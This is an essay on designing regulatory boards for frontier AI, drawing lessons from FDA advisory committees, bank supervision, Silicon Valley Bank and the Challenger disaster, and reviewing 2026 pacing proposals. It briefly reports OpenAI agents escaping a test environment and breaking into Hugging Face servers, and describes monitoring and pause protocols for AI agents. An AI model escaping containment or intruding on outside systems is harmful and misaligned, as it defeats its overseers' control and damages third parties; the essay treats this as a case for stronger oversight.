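| Examiners based in a bank | The government | Ratings that can restrict the bank | Continuous, including private records | Almost nothing |
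| METR at Anthropic | The company invites it | Advice | What the company agrees to share | A review, sometimes redacted |

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA's committees have the longest public record. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes. For new drugs, the match depended on how the committee voted and how long the researchers waited:

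| Committee's vote | FDA had approved the drug a year later | FDA had approved it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 85% | 97% |
| Against approval | 12% | 33% |

A committee's vote against approval often delayed a drug without stopping it. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Companies could gather new evidence in that time, so many of the late approvals didn't really overrule the committee. But the FDA seldom called the committee back to review the new evidence. AI advances by about 27 ECI points in 700 days, so a board's advice on a model would be of little use by then.

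An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), seems to show the opposite. It covered 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency tended to be more cautious than its advisers when the two disagreed. Daval and colleagues point out that it followed each drug for only a year and so missed most of the late approvals.

The FDA sometimes goes against its advisers because it will accept weaker evidence than they want. In 2019 a committee voted 8–5 to wait for more trial results on selinexor, a blood cancer drug, but the FDA approved it for patients who had already had many other treatments (MedCity News, *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*, 2019). Two years later it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it. The agency argued that the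 drug cleared protein deposits from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*, the FDA says it pays more attention to the reasoning behind a vote than to the totals.

The FDA's agreement with its advisers is also weak evidence that they influence it, because they may just be predicting what it was going to do. The agency also decides when to ask them, so it can avoid having to defy a vote by not holding a meeting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 55% of the drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

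An AI law should list the events that require the board to meet, such as a model that scores seven points above the last one fully reviewed, or a disagreement between a developer and its evaluator. The final decision on release can stay with an official who answers to elected politicians, because it involves trade-offs that experts have no special right to settle. But if the official wants to release a model against the board's advice, the law could require published reasons and a short wait, to give a court or legislature time to step in.

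### Members with ties to the industry

Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. At the UK's AI Security Institute, the chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A board that excluded everyone who had worked for an AI developer would lose much of the available expertise.

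Evidence from drug committees suggests that the kind of tie matters. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings and found that removing members with conflicts of interest would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that members with financial ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to support the drug, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. The 2008–2015 study found no significant link between members' conflicts and whether the FDA disagreed with a committee, but that doesn't show the members voted impartially.

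No one who owns shares in an AI developer or is currently paid by one should sit on an AI review board. Former employees could be acceptable after a waiting period, as long as no single company's former staff dominate the board.

The choice of members for a particular meeting can matter too. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the voting members were temporary. The majority of temporary members agreed with the FDA's eventual action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. That gap could easily be due to chance, but fixed terms would remove the temptation to pick friendly advisers.

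### What examiners learn inside a bank

An advisory committee sees only what the company and the agency show it, while bank examiners can inspect a bank directly. Some examiners have worked on site year-round at the largest American banks.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tried to measure what this access adds. They predicted the rating from each of 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies, using earlier ratings, accounts and market data. The predictions explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. Ratings from on-site examinations differed from the predictions by 0.027 of a grade more than ratings from remote ones, and this gap, about 12% of the average difference, came mostly from privately held banks. Examiners based more than 50 miles away gave ratings closer to the predictions.

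These effects are small, and a departure can reflect an examiner's temperament as well as new information. But the pattern makes sense, because a visit should reveal more when outsiders know little. AI developers publish little about their unreleased models, so they probably resemble the private banks in this respect.

In 1983, the office supervising savings and loan associations across a large southern district moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) reports that 37 of the 48 supervision staff quit, leaving two field agents for almost 500 lenders. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche later found that these lenders took more risks than similar ones elsewhere and were more likely to fail.

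Examiners who stay in one bank for years may start to see its problems as the managers do. In 2013 a team of international regulators advised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to move its resident examiners out of the largest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners-in-Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. An AI regulator could keep permanent access to a company's records and systems while basing its evaluators in a government office and sending them to the company often.

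### Silicon Valley Bank

Access is of little use if nobody acts on what it reveals. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and customers could withdraw them at once. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected withdrawals of another $100 billion the next day, when California's regulator closed the bank.

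The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, had seen many of the bank's problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In seven months, AI capabilities rise by about eight ECI points.

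The Federal Reserve's own staff, in their review, blamed a habit of collecting more evidence and seeking consensus. The larger team that took over in 2021 also inherited the view that the bank was well managed, and some staff doubted that they could reasonably downgrade it so soon after a satisfactory rating. The first downgrade came in August 2022.

The same review also attributed the failure to looser rules that followed a 2018 law, and to pressure on supervisors to reduce the burden on banks. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Starling, an outside firm, cleared the 2018 law in a newer review and instead blamed divided authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and its regional banks. Starling also found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022.

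Neither reviewer was fully detached. The first was judging its own institution. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the second, Starling, appeared to have close ties to the official who designed the looser rules. But the two reviews agree that supervisors failed to act effectively on what they knew. ABA Banking Journal reports similar criticism from the Federal Reserve's inspector general.

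An AI board could guard against this delay with a deadline. If a developer hasn't resolved a serious finding within, say, 60 days, a restriction on the model would take effect automatically unless the board voted to extend the time and published its reasons. Disagreement among supervisors would then no longer hold up the restriction.

### How exceptions become the standard

Silicon Valley Bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with one breach by changing the assumptions in its model. The earlier breaches had not led to anything terrible, which made the next one easier to accept.

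The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed. The original design allowed no damage to these rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a safety margin, and kept flying. Later flights came back with worse damage. Each time, engineers and managers compared it with what they had already accepted and judged it tolerable.

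Vaughan's account is disturbing because people mostly followed the rules. They recorded the exceptions and wrote technical justifications for them. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials pushed back. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument.

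*Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and the 24 earlier flights without a loss were poor evidence of safety, because they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of almost 12%. Engineers sometimes need to relax a limit that is too strict, but they should be able to explain why the limit was wrong, not just point to the lack of a disaster so far.

Steady growth in AI encourages the same mistake. Each model is only slightly stronger than the last, so each exception looks small, and releases come so often that a long run without serious harm builds up quickly. Suppose a developer releases 15 models every half-year. The chance that any one release causes a serious incident starts at 0.1% and doubles every half-year:

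| Half-year | Chance per release | Chance of an incident in that half-year | Chance of no incident since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 11% | 80% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 21% | 63% |

There is an 80% chance that the board will have seen 60 releases without a serious incident after two years. Its members would then probably feel confident, but the next six months carry slightly more risk than the previous two years combined.

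Fixed baselines make this drift visible. Every report to the board should show the original limit, the current result and the number of exceptions already granted. Exceptions should also expire. A developer that wants to renew one would have to make the full case again, and could not rely mainly on the lack of accidents.

Rotating reviewers brings in people who haven't grown used to the exceptions. A report by GAO, the congressional auditor, lists rotating lead examiners among 11 ways one bank regulator tries to avoid capture, where a regulator starts to serve the industry instead of the public. But Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners are consistently tougher than others, so a new examiner can change a bank's rating even if the bank hasn't changed. New people also take time to learn, as the team that took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank did. The board could replace its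 lead reviewer every two years, keep the rest of the team, and ask the new lead to write an independent assessment before reading the previous one.

Dissent should go in writing directly to the decision-maker, so that managers in between can't filter it out. GAO also recommended that examiners keep drafts of their conclusions and supervisory letters, which lets an auditor see whether a warning became milder on its way up. An AI board could publish dissents with its decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

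### A sound conclusion with weak support

METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows why a board should judge a report's argument as well as its conclusion. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

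Besides doubting Anthropic's staff survey, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

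A board that recorded only "risk very low" would have treated the weak argument as acceptable, and Anthropic could have reused it for a stronger model. METR published its original review alongside an updated version that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the company had first submitted. A public board should do the same, because a developer that can quietly repair its report after the review has less reason to get it right the first time.

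### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some proposals would give outsiders continuous access. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI has promised to admit third-party safety monitors. METR has already tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents working inside the companies.

Such evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that this arrangement can be fragile. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

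OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to the researchers' letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

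It is unclear from the public evidence who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the three researchers disclosed. They addressed their letter to three of the company's own oversight bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Those bodies belong to the company whose decision is in dispute, so even a fair answer from them might not convince outsiders. The researchers also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly.

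Clearer rules would help whichever account is true. The law could let any employee speak in confidence to an authorised evaluator, who would have to protect the company's secrets. A company would have to show the regulator its evidence before dismissing someone over such a conversation. This would protect honest staff without excusing someone who gave secrets to a competitor. Evaluators need protection too. In 2026 senators questioned the Federal Reserve about reports that it had removed bank examiners after executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. Those reports remain allegations, but an AI law could prevent the problem by requiring written cause for removing an evaluator.

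### How many people the work needs

The British and American institutes that might support such a board are small. The UK government put £100 million into its institute's predecessor in 2023, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the annual budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. The Institute for Progress and Representative Trahan's office both put the current budget at $15 million. By comparison, the three main federal bank regulators together budgeted or spent almost $3.9 billion a year on supervision, based on figures for 2019 and 2020 cited by Beyhaghi and colleagues.

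The number of specialists a board needs is:

specialists = reviews per year × days per review × people per review / 365

Under the 7-point rule for updated models, five developers would need a total of ten reviews a year. If each review takes six people 75 days and specialists have no idle time, the board needs about 12 specialists, compared with 185 if it reviewed every release.

Steady growth alone wouldn't increase the number of reviews per developer under the 7-point rule, but new companies may reach the frontier and new tools may trigger extra reviews. Each review will probably also take longer, because stronger models need longer and harder tests. In July the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*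 (2026).

If the number of reviews and the length of each both grow by 50% a year, staff must grow by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times a year:

| Situation | Specialists, 7-point rule | Specialists, every release |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 185 |
| In three years, if only the number of reviews grows | 42 | 624 |
| In three years, if reviews also get longer | 140 | 2,107 |

The UK's 100 specialists could keep up with the 7-point rule for about two and a half years, but only if they gave up all their other research. At $300,000 per specialist, CAISI's $11 million would pay for about 37 people, enough to keep up for 16 months. The increase to $28 million would add another 14 months.

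Automated testing could reduce these numbers, but to keep the staff constant it would have to make each specialist 2.25 times as productive every year. The Federal Reserve's record shows the risk of assuming that the same staff will cope. From 2016 to 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%, so the assets per supervisor rose by about 41%. A regulator could avoid this by linking its budget to the number of reviews due and the time recent reviews have taken. Its funding would then grow with its workload, instead of depending on legislators to raise it after a failure.

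## What the institution does if growth speeds up

Even if its budget follows the workload, a regulator can expand only as fast as it can hire. If growth doubles, or one model arrives two years ahead of the trend, the regulator has to act with the staff and powers it already has. Given the readings of late 2026, legislators need a plan for that case as early as they need one for ordinary growth.

### Two designs in two worlds

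Suppose two agencies each oversee five developers, and each developer makes 30 releases a year. The first agency expects steady growth. It revises its rules every year through a three-month process and fully reviews a model only after a gain of seven ECI points. The second expects jumps, meaning single models that gain 28 points, or two years of progress at Epoch AI's September rate. It therefore reviews every release for 75 days before anyone, including the developer's own staff, may use it.

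| Design | Growth stays steady | One model gains 28 points at once |
|---|---|---|
| Built for steady growth | 12 specialists; rules at most 17.5 points behind | Rules up to 45.5 points behind; a small team facing an unfamiliar model |
| Built for jumps | 185 specialists; every release waits 75 days | Reviewers examine the model before anyone uses it |

If growth stays steady, the second agency spends about $51 million a year more than the first and delays every improvement, including most safety improvements. Only about ten of its 150 yearly reviews would be of a model that had gained seven points. Reviewers who find nothing new 14 times out of 15 will probably get used to approving, and may keep doing so when the jump comes.

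The first agency's mismatch is rarer but could be much worse. Let q be the chance of a jump, J the loss if a jump catches the steady design unprepared, and S the waste if the jump design never meets one. Building for jumps is worthwhile if:

q × J > (1 − q) × S

If q, the chance of fast takeoff, is one in three, as Christiano estimates, J only has to be twice S, but if q is 5%, J has to be 19 times S. Nobody can estimate J well, and people who disagree about q will disagree about the design.

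A third design avoids most of this dispute. The agency runs the cheap system day to day and keeps powers and people in reserve for when measurements leave the expected range. The reserve costs money every year, but far less than reviewing everything. The reserve doesn't help if a model does damage before anyone has measured it, so the tests for specific dangers and the limits on internal use have to be in force all the time.

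### Which tools fail first

The lag formula shows how much growth each tool can take. If an agency wants its evidence to be no more than 20 points old, a tool fails once growth exceeds 20 divided by the greatest age of its evidence in years:

| Tool | Oldest evidence | Fails when growth exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| New rule every two years, 18-month process | 42 months | 5.7 points a year |
| New rule every year, three-month process | 15 months | 16 points a year |
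| Yearly review of models on the market | 12 months | 20 points a year |
| Company risk report every six months | 6 months | 40 points a year |
| 75-day review of a single model | 2.5 months | 97 points a year |

The 20-point limit is arbitrary, but with any other limit, written rules would still fail first and individual reviews last. Even yearly revision, which works at 14 points a year, fails at 19, the average rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

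Tools that use points instead of dates still work when growth speeds up, but only if the agency has enough staff. If growth doubles, a seven-point review rule still catches every seven-point gain, but the five developers need 20 reviews a year instead of ten, and the agency needs 25 specialists instead of 12. With growth at 28 points a year, a model in a three-month staged release would reach the public after the frontier had moved seven points, which would give developers more reason to ask for an exemption.

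New laws are the slowest response. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would not apply until 18 months after the vote. At 14 points a year, the frontier would move 21 points in that time. It would move 31.5 points if growth doubled nine months after the vote, and 42 points if growth doubled on the day of the vote.

The Act's emergency power would start almost immediately, so for a year and a half officials could order a company to stop but would have few evaluators to advise them when to do so. Congress could narrow this gap by starting with the provisions that need little hiring, such as a duty to report the scores of unreleased models and a right to see company records. It could also let the remaining duties start early if growth leaves its expected range. To stay within 20 points at the doubled rate, those duties would have to start within about eight and a half months.

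### A trigger, temporary powers and a way back

The trigger should be hard to set off by chance. If one record in 20 lands above Epoch AI's range by chance, two in a row will do so in about one pair in 400, or in about 2% of years. The true figure is somewhat higher, because each record has to beat the last one, so a high record makes the next one high as well.

If growth doubled, the second record would typically arrive about six and a half months later, when the frontier was already seven or eight points beyond the forecast. That delay seems acceptable for a change in the growth rate but is too long for a sudden jump, so a single record far outside the range, say by ten points, should be enough for the institution to act.

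OpenAI gave a real example of a triggered slowdown in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. After the break-in, it also stopped its models from working in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume.

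One part of OpenAI's new monitoring would suit a regulator well. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas at Silicon Valley Bank it led to more months of study. OpenAI was less clear about resuming work. It said the largest run would wait for more evidence of alignment, but it didn't say how much evidence, or who outside the company would check it.

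A regulator could have temporary powers to make companies wait before using a new model in AI research, require monthly reports on unreleased models, and borrow testers from other agencies. These measures apply equally to every frontier developer and don't require officials to decide on the spot which model is too dangerous.

The emergency powers could last 90 days, about as long as the agency needs to write new rules. If new records have fallen back into the expected range by then, the powers lapse. If growth has settled at a faster rate, the agency recalculates its timetable. At 28 points a year, it would need a new rule every five or six months, and the emergency would end once the first one is in force, even though growth is still fast. No one should ask for an extension unless growth is still accelerating.

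Emergency powers often outlast the emergencies that justified them, as happened with American export controls. Congress put an end date on many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006. An end date is therefore weak protection if the people who hold a power can renew it, or if renewal becomes routine. In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that each extension of an emergency require a larger majority of legislators, rising to 80%. An AI law could copy this and require an independent evaluator to publish a new measurement before each vote.

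### Keeping options open

The case for a reserve is part of a broader argument against relying on forecasts of steady growth. Caputo (2025) explains that as long as progress came mostly from larger training runs, regulators could track the chips and energy that companies used and roughly predict the next model, which made planning around steady growth attractive. But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up, so a regulator who watched only chips would have missed the change.

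Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI conclude in *Radical Optionality* that governments should make sure they can decide well when they have to, rather than rely on uncertain predictions about how transformative AI will arrive. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney quotes their argument and adds an example of how quickly expert advice can reverse. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers mostly wanted developers to include alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted. Many now want it left out because it can also teach models how to evade safeguards. A law that had required developers to include it would now be causing the problem these researchers want to prevent.

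Some options are cheap. Watney, who heads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully capable CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. He also proposes a reserve of engineers with security clearances who could move quickly from AI companies into government. Drafting laws in advance is even cheaper, and it matters because legislatures tend to act in bursts. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States created NASA, DARPA and a national education programme within a year. If nobody has worked out the details beforehand, legislators will use whatever text is available, including any that companies supply.

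People who disagree about the future can also agree on a conditional plan. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI policy to different beliefs about how quickly AI will transform the physical world. Someone who expects slow change should think growth is unlikely to trigger strict temporary powers, and so can accept them while expecting to lose little.

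The option to react quickly loses its value if nobody uses it in time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the company had supported transparency laws and data collection partly because they kept a fast reaction possible. He now considers these measures insufficient and worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology. An institution can postpone a decision indefinitely in the name of flexibility, so it has good reason to fix in advance what will trigger a response.

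### Drawing a line on a slope

If AI progress speeds up gradually, politicians will have no obvious day to act, so governments could agree on a trigger in advance. The United States, for example, might commit to pausing frontier development for a month once a panel of experts, guided by agreed benchmarks, declares that AI has begun to sharply accelerate its own progress. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to negotiate rules for the period ahead.

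A deliberate step like this has some advantages over gradual change. Everyone knows in advance when the debate will happen, so researchers and officials can prepare for it. Delegates would also know much more about the technology than they do now. And a public declaration makes it harder for people to accept each small increase in danger just because it resembles the last one.

The line would be partly arbitrary, and waiting for it to be crossed could distract governments from harms that build up below it. A month is also useful only at intermediate speeds. The delegates would arrive too late if progress sped up within days, and ordinary politics could be enough if it took decades.

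The capability level at which governments pause AI development affects how safe the pause is. *AI breakout time*, a forum post on enforceable pauses, points out that better models speed up work on their successors, so the last part of the path to dangerous capabilities takes the least time. Suppose going from 60% to 80% of the way takes eight months and the rest takes four. A cheater would then need a year to finish from a pause at 60%, but only four months from a pause at 80%. A lower threshold gives inspectors more time to catch cheating, but countries would have to stop when the danger is less obvious.

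### The pacing proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together.

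In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation that covers risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

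The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds the next without human understanding.

Anthropic also announced two steps of its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models, and may lengthen this wait later. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a much longer wait for everyone, and attributes the difference to investor pressure.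 Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate.

A regulator could base the length of the wait on what it has to do in that time. Fourteen days is about enough for METR to run a basic evaluation. A full review takes 75 days, which falls within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests.

### Why six weeks may buy only three days

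The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far each measure would postpone later milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks |
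| 14-day wait for each new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first figure is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. Losing two and a half days out of 42 means about 94% of the progress would have happened anyway. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

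A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every generation. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor also arrives later, and the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They explain that the delay is this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

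These numbers are very uncertain, and the second study doesn't confirm the first, since both use the same model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But the reasoning seems sound. A waiting period delays research little when AI contributes little to it, and has a larger effect when AI is driving the acceleration. That makes it a better emergency tool than a one-off delay to training.

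Despite the small estimate, Anthropic's delay still has value, because six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if they barely slow the frontier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports Amodei's defence that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while the forecasters are describing how much it benefits the public, so both could be right.

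### Capture, rivals abroad and proof

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In September, Karpf (2026) had made a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and that the industry should not police itself. The charge is weakest against the waiting period, which hurts the leader most because its rivals can use the time to catch up. It is stronger against expensive testing duties and against letting companies write the definitions. Officials should therefore set the trigger and the length of the wait, whoever first proposed them.

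A related weakness of voluntary commitments is that the company can rewrite them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February.

Foreign competition limits how long a country can delay on its own. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of 3.5 to five months, Lifland's estimate for the longer wait, would use up between 29% and 83% of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more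 than the lead allows, and would rather pause AI research soon while negotiating with China. On either view, a country can wait a few months on its own, but that wait can't replace an agreement.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The announcement doesn't rule this out.

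A waiting period is easier to check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue, because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency, and a higher body would later confirm or revoke the decision.

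The fingerprint proves which version of the model existed on a given day, but not what the company did with it. To check that, the auditor would need the logs of every system running the model and a way to find systems missing from the logs. Evaluators inside the company could review the logs and search for missing systems. They should start before the trigger fires, because they will need several months to learn what normal use looks like.
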